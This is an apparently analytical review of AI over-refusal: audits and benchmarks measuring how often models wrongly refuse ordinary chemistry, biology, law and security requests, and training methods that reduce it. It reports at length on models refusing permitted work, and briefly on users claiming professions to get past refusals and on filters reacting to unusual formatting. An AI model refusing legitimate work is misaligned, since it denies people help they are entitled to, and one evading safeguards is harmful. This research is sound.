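Before building their system, Shao and colleagues asked 22 models for help making, preparing or obtaining various compounds. Two hundred were reference compounds, each of which had shown no activity in any of at least six toxicity tests. The team split these into two equal groups based on each compound's similarity to its closest match in their collection of risky substances. Similarity was 0.40 to 0.70 in the near group and below 0.30 in the far group.

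Models refused the near group slightly less often than the far group (5.4% of cases against 6.8%), which is good evidence that resemblance did not cause many refusals at this level of similarity. The gap is too small to suggest that resemblance makes refusals less likely, particularly because one model, GPT-5.4 mini, produced 108 of the 267 refusals.

Resemblance did seem to affect what the models wrote. When asked only to identify the compounds, they mentioned a legal or regulatory status for 6.9% of the near group and 4.0% of the far group. Some of these remarks may have been correct, since an ordinary chemical can be regulated. Still, the models may associate certain structures with controlled drugs but rarely refuse because of it.

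Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SafeMol*, which presents a method for training models that read both molecular structures and text to refuse dangerous requests. The team tested a trained model on 122 ordinary requests for laboratory procedures involving safe molecules. It wrongly refused 19 when it received only text and 13 when it also received the molecules' structures. The molecules in the refused requests had an average similarity of 0.28 to the hazardous molecules in the training data, compared with 0.25 for those in the answered requests. The team concluded that over-refusal was not strongly related to similarity.

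The averages are based on very few refusals, and the maximum values are less reassuring. The model refused to answer about every test molecule with a similarity above 0.36. The highest similarity was 0.64, and that molecule may have been the only one above 0.36. Most of the SafeMol molecules would also have been too unlike the hazardous ones to qualify for the near group in the other study.

That near group does not contain very close lookalikes either, with a median similarity of 0.45 and a maximum of 0.69. Together, the two studies make resemblance an unlikely explanation for most refusals of ordinary chemistry, but they provide almost no evidence about pairs as close as the cough medicine and its mirror image.

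### What else could drive refusals

The type of request may explain mistaken refusals better than the molecule does. SafeMol's training data paired each hazardous molecule with requests for a procedure, which the model should refuse, and with harmless tasks, which it should answer. After training, the model refused 1% of the harmless tasks involving hazardous molecules, but 11% to 16% of the requests for procedures involving safe ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without this training, refused 0% and 15%, respectively.

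The wording of a request also affects refusals. Wang and colleagues kept the molecules the same but replaced SafeMol's familiar instructions with six new ones, some of which sounded suspicious. Refusals of procedures for safe molecules rose from 16% to 30% with text alone and from 11% to 25% with structures.

*MolRGen* (2026) found that wording could cause problems even when users had not chosen a molecule. It tests whether models can design new molecules with requested properties, a routine task in drug discovery. The chemistry model ether0 refused at least once on 983 of 1,000 prompts, often treating a standard request to optimise a property as harmful. Overall, it refused about 11% of attempts to generate a molecule. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of refusal, about 35 attempts at a prompt would give a 98% chance of at least one refusal. The spread of refusals across nearly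 all prompts suggests that the form of the task triggered them, since a few dangerous-looking targets would have affected only a few prompts.

The form of a request can matter too. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) found that GPT-4o refused half of its questions about laboratory safety and 37% of those about hand-drawn molecules, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused none in either set. Both models are now old, but the difficulty remains that a question about avoiding a hazard has to mention the hazard. Shao and colleagues rewrote requests about 13 risky compounds and 13 matched controls in 16 different ways. The filter Llama Guard blocked 34% of the requests about the controls and only 26% of those about the risky compounds. When the requests were written in one unusual text format, it blocked 12 of the 13 controls. The filter was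 evidently reacting more to unfamiliar formatting than to chemistry.

A compound's reputation probably has some influence on refusals. In the 22-model audit, models refused 22.1% of operational requests about the risky compounds and 6.1% of those about the reference compounds. The requests were parallel, so formatting can't explain the difference. A name or structure can also distort how a model interprets the rest of a request. When Shao and colleagues added a compound's identity to requests that had left it out, their small model changed its classification of the request type in 11% of cases before training on the four types and 0.06% afterward.

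Developers' choices explain much of the remaining variation. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) tested four models on the same 512 prompts, mostly about controlled substances and pharmaceuticals. Refusal rates ranged from 0% for a Mistral model to 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are not false-positive rates, because many of the prompts were dual-use. The audit's reference compounds allow a cleaner comparison within one company. GPT-5.4 mini refused 108 of the 200 requests and GPT-5.5 refused 21. Both models received the same molecules, so the molecules' properties cannot explain the fivefold difference.

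## Tests that pair harmless requests with harmful ones

A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model reacted to a hazard or to the words around it. To find out, an auditor can write a matched pair of requests, one harmless and one harmful, with the same task and nearly the same wording. If the model detects the hazard, its decision should change between them, so an unchanged decision counts as a failure. In counterfactual image tests, a changed label is the failure, because the auditor changes only something that should not matter, such as skin colour.

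An auditor needs both halves of the pair because a model that always answers or always refuses would get a perfect score on one of them.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ from them as little as possible. One safe question is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Its unsafe counterpart replaces the process with a person.

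Meta's Llama 2, run with its original instructions, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 22%. A Mistral model refused almost none, but also complied with even the most unsafe requests. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false alarms to lexical overfitting, in which a model becomes too sensitive to particular words.

Within a year, newer models could answer nearly all the safe questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used language models to write its prompts. One model turned harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of a separate set of 600 toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones.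 The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order.

Automation makes the labels less certain. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the prompts in a batch are toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that pass will be toxic. Selecting the prompts that models refuse would tend to concentrate these mistakes in the hard set, so some of its apparent false alarms may be correct refusals.

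### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to computational protein design. Its 141 prompts come in 47 bundles of three, and each bundle sets one task at three levels of risk. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most strictly controlled organisms. In one bundle, all three prompts ask for a plan to design a protein that binds tightly to the target, as many drugs do.

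The team sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models in May 2026, and other language models classified the answers. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Refusal rates on the benign prompts alone ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

The paired prompts are matched well, but not perfectly. In the published example, the dual-use prompt describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the American legal term for the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. A filter could classify that prompt correctly from those words alone.

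### Youden's J

A high refusal rate can come from caution about dangerous requests or from refusing nearly everything. To separate the two, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of benign requests refused

In their main analysis, the dual-use prompts stand in for dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90.9% of all the prompts and Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6%, so the two look about equally cautious. But their scores are very different:

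Claude Opus 4.7: J = 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234

Kimi K2.6: J = 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038

Opus 4.7 at least refused dual-use requests more often than benign ones. Kimi's refusals hardly depended on the risk.

For matched pairs, J is the share of pairs in which a model refuses only the harmful request minus the share in which it refuses only the harmless one. Suppose a model refuses both requests in 60 of 100 pairs, only the harmful one in 25, only the harmless one in 5, and neither in 10. It refuses 85% of the harmful requests and 65% of the harmless ones, so J is 0.20. The 60 pairs in which it refuses both cancel out, leaving 0.25 − 0.05. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, so J penalises both extremes, as the chemistry alignment index does. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), which uses J for a different problem, notes that random guessing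 also scores 0, whatever the ratio of positive to negative examples.

J can show that a model has become worse even when a higher overall refusal rate looks like progress. Overall refusals rose from 75.0% to 90.9% between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the increase came from benign and borderline requests, and J fell from 0.671 to 0.234.

Choosing a model by J also means accepting a particular trade between misses and false alarms. In the notation of Elkan's cost rule, with π as the base rate, J ranks models by their expected cost only if

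π × C_FN = (1 − π) × C_FP

Grok 4.20 had the highest J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. It scored 0.787, refusing 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.677, refusing 100% and 32.3%. J gives the two rates equal weight, which at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is appropriate only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. At that base rate, Sonnet would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 1,600 times as bad.

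The score depends even more on which requests count as dangerous. A dual-use request may be legitimate, so the team also wrote 15 controls with an openly harmful aim, which any cautious model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17.0% of the dual-use prompts but 96.0% of the controls. Its J is 0.132 when calculated with the dual-use prompts and 0.922 with the controls, which moves it from eighth place to second. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.379 to 0.064 because it refused only 10.7% of the controls.

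Applied Scientific Intelligence's live *RefusalBench* leaderboard uses the controls, so its J scores don't match those in the paper's main analysis. It also includes Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts. This is down from 77% for Opus 4.7, although two of the three models that judged the answers had changed in the meantime.

### Filters that act before the model reasons

In RefusalBench, models write plans. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps using software tools. A team of 14 experts wrote 61 Routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional Red-Team tasks that conceal a hazard. One Routine task, which resembles work on antivenom, calls for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin. The text of one Red-Team task reads like an ordinary laboratory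 request, and only an analysis of the attached file shows that the task concerns a toxin.

The team tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of Routine attempts and between 1% and 62% of Red-Team attempts. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team ones, so its J would be negative.

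The test's design makes a negative J likely. The Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, so the wording in both sets is misleading about the hazard. This is a fair test of whether a system can judge the hazard without relying on the wording, but it doesn't hold wording constant as a matched pair does. The team also says that the Routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that developers may reasonably differ over refusing them, so 7% to 74% is not a range of false-positive rates.

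Most of the refusals came from the AI companies' filters, which blocked requests before they reached the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of Routine attempts and the model itself refused another 4%, or about 7% of the attempts that reached it. Retraining GPT-5.5 to be more permissive could have reduced the total from 44% to 40% at most, so only a change to the filter would have made much difference to a biologist.

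Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to surface text, partly because configurations that refused many Routine tasks also refused many Red-Team ones (a correlation of 0.91). This correlation is weak evidence, because it would also appear if some companies were stricter than others. All 16 configurations come from four companies, and half use Claude models. The direct comparison between keyword-rich and keyword-poor tasks is better evidence.

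The team also suggests that reasoning could help agents detect more real threats. In a second version of the test, agents had to judge whether to accept each task instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of Routine tasks rose from 4% to 20% of attempts in one harness, so false alarms increased more than detection did. Telling a model to look for hazards may make it flag harmless tasks too. The filters blocked so many requests that both comparisons rest on small samples.

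LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, reports that a later model, Grok 4.6, refused more than half of the Red-Team tasks and answered more than half of the Routine ones, the only model it had tested to do both. Grok 4.6's J is therefore above zero, but a model could meet both thresholds and still refuse almost half of the Routine tasks. Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself rather than a filter.

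### BioTIER's milder result

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, found much less over-refusal. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt had to win unanimous approval in review. The prompts fall into three sets:

| Prompts | Subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 249 | Topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | Nobody, apart from vetted safety testers |
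| 149 | Dual-use biomedical research | Verified scientists |
| 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to the risk boundary | Everyone |

The team sent each prompt to 52 models ten times and counted refusals as correct on the first two sets. On those sets, models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of prompts. On the harmless set, most models answered more than 98% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3% and 78.7%.

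SecureBio's summary of the test it built, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, describes these mistakes as judgement calls at the edge of risk. The detailed results mostly support this. Of the 144 harmless prompts, 60 are on borderline subjects, such as how pathogens evolve or the history of weapons programmes. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of these (38%) and 10 of the other 84 (12%). Opus 4.7 usually refused 21 (35%) and 7 (8%). Refusing around a tenth of ordinary biology questions is still a serious fault, and Sonnet's refusals included three of the six prompts on protein engineering.

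### Why the tests disagree

Different panels of models cannot explain the disagreement, because the gap is just as wide for models that appear in both RefusalBench and BioTIER:

| Model | Benign prompts refused in RefusalBench | Harmless prompts refused in BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
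| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2–5% |

Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the gap. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short, and many are requests for an explanation, while RefusalBench's are requests for design work. Refusal rates within RefusalBench also varied by task. For harmless human proteins, Anthropic's four models refused 10% of requests for help predicting a structure and 84% of requests for help designing an enzyme.

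BioTIER's dangerous prompts also tend to be longer and more practical than its harmless ones. A model could score well by treating a long, practical request as a sign of danger. This would cause false alarms for working scientists, few of which BioTIER would detect.

Tests can also label similar requests differently, so refusing them can make a model look worse on one test and better on another. BioSecBench-Refusal classes the design of a binder for cobra toxin as Routine, so a refusal looks like excessive caution. RefusalBench puts a very similar request, for a binder to a bacterial toxin, in its dual-use tier, where a refusal raises a model's J.

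BioTIER also counts a refusal of any of its 149 dual-use prompts as correct, so a model could refuse a virologist without verified access far more often than its score on the harmless set suggests.

None of this explains Kimi K2.6 very well. It answered roughly 80% of the BioTIER prompts that it should have refused, yet it refused more than 90% of RefusalBench's requests about harmless human proteins. A model that answers so many hazardous prompts is unlikely to refuse so many harmless ones. The two teams may have accessed the model through services with different filters, or their judges may have classified its answers differently. Someone should read a sample of the answers before treating either figure as a property of the model.

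The authors' interests roughly match their findings. RefusalBench's five authors all work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and wrote the paper for researchers who want models to run protein-design projects. BioSecBench-Refusal comes from LatchBio and American Wetware, whose staff use AI for biological work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one author, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, calling his daily experience with these models "one of frustration". SecureBio works to prevent biological catastrophes, and several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development. Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

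These interests could influence which tasks seem typical and which refusals seem reasonable, though they don't make any of the results wrong. Outsiders can check RefusalBench most easily, because its 141 main prompts and its code are public. LatchBio has released only two of the 107 tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, and SecureBio shares BioTIER on request. Both have good reason not to publish dangerous questions, but that reason applies much less to the harmless ones.

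### What a sound audit needs

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. The disagreements above suggest what a better test would include.

The labels should come from experts who judge the whole request. RefusalBench assigns its risk levels from official lists and a protein database, which is consistent and easy to repeat, but this method can't distinguish making a toxin from neutralising one. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they have no expert judgements on whether refusals of the riskier prompts were justified. It would also help to know how often experts disagree. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a study of hate-speech filters, compares each system with individual native speakers who judged the same cases, which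 avoids holding software to a higher standard than people meet.

Harmless test items should come from real work and differ in more than a name. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system that refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. If the plans are independent, the upper limit on its refusal rate is about 1%. But all 288 come from three templates, and 280 of them differ only in the name of a gene. If each template counted as one item, no refusals in three items would be compatible with a refusal rate as high as 63%. The evidence supports an upper limit somewhere between these two figures.

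The same caution applies to clearly dangerous controls, which an audit needs to identify models that answer everything. RefusalBench sent each of its 15 controls five times. If a model refused all 75 attempts, the lower bound on its true refusal rate is 95% if the attempts are independent, but only about 78% if each prompt counts once. Adding more varied controls would help much more than repeating the same ones.

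An audit should also record separately what the filter blocks and what the model refuses, because a combined score can make an ineffective filter look effective. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), two set-ups with Claude Opus passed the overall test of a safeguard added after the model. The developer's own safeguards contributed 55.3 points to the result, while the added one contributed −4.3 points in one set-up and nothing in the other.

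Tests should also count partial answers separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of RefusalBench's dual-use requests, but fully answered only 16% and partly answered 64%. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) measures how much help a model gives, and what kind, as the user's intent changes from benign to malicious while the task stays roughly the same.

Tests should report results separately for each group of users. Anthropic's models refused 44% of RefusalBench's benign prompts on average, but that average doesn't show how often they refused people who predict structures or people who design enzymes. Users can also be grouped by language, and the hate-speech study reports results separately for eleven languages.

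Finally, the auditor has to adjust the results to match real traffic. Nearly three-quarters of BioTIER's prompts are ones that a model should refuse, and 60 of its 144 harmless prompts lie near the boundary. Suppose that in practice only 5% of harmless biology questions are near the boundary and 1 biology request in 1,000 is dangerous. Both numbers are invented. Using Sonnet 4.6's refusal rates for the two kinds of harmless prompt,

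false-positive rate = 0.05 × 38% + 0.95 × 12% ≈ 13%

which is well below the 24% that the test set gives. Precision falls much further. On BioTIER's own mix of prompts, about 92% of Sonnet's refusals are correct. In a million real requests, it would refuse about 960 dangerous ones and 130,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct.

Audit results soon go out of date. When SecureBio retested four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first test, GPT-5.5 refused 52% of the prompts it should refuse, down from 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 74%, up from 46%, apparently because Google had added a filter. Gemini still answered almost all the harmless prompts, which may mean that the filter is very precise or that BioTIER's harmless questions are too easy to show how much it hinders working biologists. Rerunning RefusalBench's benign prompts would help show which explanation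 is right.

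## Training models on harmless lookalikes

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by changing the examples that teach a language model when to refuse. Anthropic trains its separate filters partly on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and researchers have tried related methods on language models. In four experiments published in 2026, small models learned to answer many more harmless lookalikes while still refusing most plainly harmful requests. One experiment included technical questions about databases, but none measured over-refusal on specialist work close to a hazard, such as malware analysis or virology.

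### How safety training creates surface cues

Ordinary safety training uses harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with everyday requests paired with helpful answers. If the word "shoot" is common in the harmful requests and almost absent from the everyday ones, the model can learn to refuse requests just because they contain it. Similarly, a filter trained on too little harmless chemistry can learn to flag all chemistry.

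Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, use the term "refusal trigger" for harmless wording that a model has come to associate with refusing. One of their examples concerns a filing cabinet:

| | Harmful training item | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Getting documents out of an office filing cabinet | The same |
| Purpose | Breaking in and stealing them | Retrieving them legally |
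| Answer the model should learn | A refusal | Help |

The team had a language model rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful purpose but keep as much of the rest as possible. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. Adding everyday requests to the training lowered the refusal rate only to 71%. The model refused fewer of the rewritten requests (45%) when they kept only the general idea of the original, so closeness to the harmful examples mattered.

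Everyday training examples do little to reduce mistaken refusals because few of them resemble harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 of them with 248 harmless lookalikes, the model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 5% on database questions, which use "inject", "drop" and "execute" as ordinary technical words. The rate fell from 57% to 21% on general requests, though the model had refused only 5% of these before any safety training. On one test of harmful requests, the share the model answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

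The model trained with everyday examples also refused 96% of a set of school arithmetic problems, which rarely mention anything dangerous, so trigger words can't fully explain its refusals. It had evidently learned to refuse almost anything that looked like a request for help.

### Training on reasons without a stock refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the training answers rather than the requests. A typical training answer to a harmful request starts with a stock sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then gives a reason. They suspected that the stock sentence leads models to refuse harmless requests, because a model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains an alarming word.

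The experiment used four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They were trained on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 everyday ones. Every version of the training data contained the same requests, but different parts of the answers to the harmful ones were removed or reworded. A model trained on answers that give only reasons for refusing still withholds help, for example by explaining that counterfeiting is illegal.

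The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The lookalikes are the safe questions from XSTest, and the harmful requests come from the standard collections AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Training answer to a harmful request | Lookalikes answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
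| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on both parts, but after training on the reasons alone, it explained how and still declined to help blow up a house. The other three models improved by similar amounts, as did larger models with about 70 billion parameters.

Further tests suggest that a fixed opening causes much of the drop in lookalikes answered, whatever its wording. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason cut the share answered from 71% to 44%, although the phrase isn't a refusal. With fifteen differently worded refusals, the share was 55%, higher than with one repeated refusal.

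Kim and Kim also tried adding the stock refusal only to training answers about requests containing one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, and its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. But the model answered fewer harmless questions about money whichever word had the refusal attached. That share fell from 60% to 42% with other words, and to 36% with "money". With 50 questions per word, differences of a few points mean little.

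Safety held up reasonably well. The rise from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct is a meaningful loss of safety if accurate, but a second automated judge measured a rise from 0% to 2%. On four collections that include attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, the model trained on reasons alone gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on both the reasons and the stock refusal. Removing the stock refusal therefore did not make the model less safe on those collections, but neither model was safe enough to release.

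The starting point was also poor. By 2024, leading commercial models answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions, so even 80% is well below their rate. The experiment is better evidence of what causes over-refusal than of how much a commercial developer would gain from similar training.

### Teaching the difference before teaching refusal

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used lookalikes directly. As they gave models more safety training, refusals of harmful requests and refusals of lookalikes rose together. They explain this by how training on one request affects the answer to another. If a model learns to refuse a harmful request x, the change in its probability of refusing a different request x′ is roughly

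change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how far the answers to the two requests depend on the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. If K is large, adjusting those parameters to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′. In the models tested, K was high between harmful requests and lookalikes, and ordinary safety training did not reduce it.

The team therefore added a stage before safety training. This stage used 250 lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful requests, without answers. A training penalty made the model's internal activity more similar for requests of the same kind and less similar for requests of different kinds. The penalty was strongest for the pairs that were hardest for the model to separate. Ordinary safety training followed, with 20,000 everyday requests and 1,000 other harmful requests paired with safe answers.

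The most useful comparison is with a model that received the same lookalikes as extra examples during ordinary safety training:

| Model | Training | OR-Bench lookalikes answered | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 72% |
| | Ordinary, with lookalikes added | 69% | 77% |
| | Separation first | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34% | 95% |
| | Ordinary, with lookalikes added | 53% | 95% |
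| | Separation first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 59% | 93% |
| | Ordinary, with lookalikes added | 59% | 91% |
| | Separation first | 85% | 91% |

Adding the lookalikes to ordinary training helped one model on this test but not the other two, while the separate stage helped all three with little or no loss of safety. The comparison isn't quite even, because the separate stage also used 500 harmful requests that the ordinary training apparently did not include.

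Lu and colleagues also report that their models answered 93% to 98% of XSTest's safe questions. Those figures show little about how the models handle new requests, because the extra training stage used the same questions. The OR-Bench results are more convincing because none of its prompts were used in training.

The training reduced Llama's general ability. Its accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on a test of elementary science and from 56% to 51% on a harder one, although the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on the second test. The team did not have the resources to find out whether a larger model would also lose knowledge.

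### Eighteen types of lookalike

A developer may need a model to refuse some requests on a topic and answer others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

They first trained it on about 40,000 harmful political requests, each paired with a refusal. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%.

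To counter this, the team built a set of 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in 18 types. Four types make up 71% of the set: homonyms, which have both a dangerous and a harmless meaning; safe targets, which a violent verb can't hurt; professional contexts, which use a sensitive term in legitimate work; and figurative language. Examples include "shoot" in competitive games and "morphine" in academic chemistry. Some of the other types have fewer than 100 prompts each.

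The team took the answers to these prompts from the original model, a method called self-distillation. During training, a penalty discouraged the new model from drifting away from the original on harmless prompts. For each word or part of a word, the penalty is

Σ p₀(y) × log(p₀(y) ÷ p(y))

where p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next token y, p(y) is the new model's probability, and the sum covers all possible tokens. It is zero if the two models agree completely. Since the original model rarely refused harmless questions, the lookalikes mainly preserve a skill it already had.

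Training on the 18-type set sharply reduced refusals on XSTest, but *Safety for Whom?* contradicts itself about the effect on unsafe answers. The text says that they fell too, while the caption of the relevant graph says that they rose from near zero. A rise is more likely, because a rate near zero can't fall much.

The results for a second set of lookalikes are clearer. López-Ávila and colleagues generated matched pairs of political prompts on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt concerns the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Adding nearly 5,000 harmless halves to the training had this effect on 1,539 new pairs:

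| | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts refused that should be | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the harmless halves | 32.9% | 91.9% | 0.59 |
| With the harmless halves | 4.2% | 87.7% | 0.84 |

The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts but let through about 64 more that were labelled "harmful". Whether that is a good trade depends on the policy, and so does the label. For example, many operators would let a user write an essay condemning a border agency. The team describes the boundary as a choice for each operator, not an objective fact.

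### Everyday sentences and specialist work

Much of this training and testing uses short sentences in which a dangerous-sounding word has a harmless meaning. A model can learn from them that killing a computer process differs from killing a person. Such training is unlikely to help a security analyst much, because the analyst and an attacker mean the same thing by "malware" and differ only in their purpose.

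For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 requests, all from defenders, in a competition where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 43.8% of those about securing a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. These models all date from 2024, so the rates are out of date.

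The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a listed attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. These rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained a listed word, and that those requests account for only about one in eight refusals. Teaching the models to tolerate the listed words would therefore have left most of the false refusals in place.

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A predictor based on the listed words and any statements of authorisation ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A predictor based on a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning did so 83% of the time. The surface cue that triggers refusals in specialist work may therefore be a whole subject, and a developer can't fix that problem with a list of ambiguous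 verbs.

The problem has continued in newer models. In a test of computer security tasks in its programming tool, Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless requests more often.

Synthetic lookalikes may also differ from real requests in ways that make the results look better than they are. *FalseReject* (2025) contains 16,000 of them in 44 categories, and training on them significantly reduced needless refusals. But real users leave out context. The filing-cabinet lookalike mentions that the access is legal, whereas an office manager who has lost the key would probably just ask how to open the cabinet. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to rely on the word "legally", which would be another surface cue.

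Quality checks can remove some of the most useful examples. López-Ávila and colleagues discarded 157 prompts that a safety classifier judged harmful and 63 that the original model did not answer acceptably. Some of these were presumably harmless requests that the classifier or the model had misjudged, which are the cases a developer would want to correct. Their test pairs also came from the same generator as the training pairs, so the test could not measure how the model would handle requests that people write themselves.

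### Why stating a profession does not solve the problem

Explaining who they are may not help users avoid refusals. In the competition, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Defenders might have mentioned authorisation mainly in sensitive requests, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused requests without it. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that mentioning authorisation caused some of the refusals.

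In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in small models that a law office could run on its own computers. They took 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and sex, and added a claim that the user was a defence lawyer or counsel to a supreme court. Refusals rose in three of the four models. For example, Apertus, a Swiss model, refused 4 of 200 prompts about sex without a claim and 34 when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly refused anything either way.

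The supreme court claim greatly increased Apertus's refusals in French but made little difference in German. In a check on 30 real legal documents, the claim raised Llama 3.1's refusals in English from 3 to 16.

Both teams' results may reflect training on dishonest requests, in which people often claim a profession to get past a refusal. Bayes' rule shows what such a claim is worth:

odds of harm after the claim = odds before it × (share of harmful users who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

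If harmful and honest users make the claim equally often, it doesn't help the model tell them apart. If, for example, 40% of harmful users and 20% of honest users made it, the claim would double the odds of harm, and greater suspicion would be reasonable. Anyone can easily type the same sentence, so there is no reason to expect honest users to make the claim more often than harmful ones. The ratio can't be estimated from either study, because all the requests were legitimate.

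The legal prompts were harmless whoever sent them, so the models should have answered them with or without the claim. Better training examples could teach models to do that. But training on lookalikes can't teach a model how to answer a dual-use request when the right answer depends on who is asking. Trusted access schemes therefore check users' identities outside the conversation.
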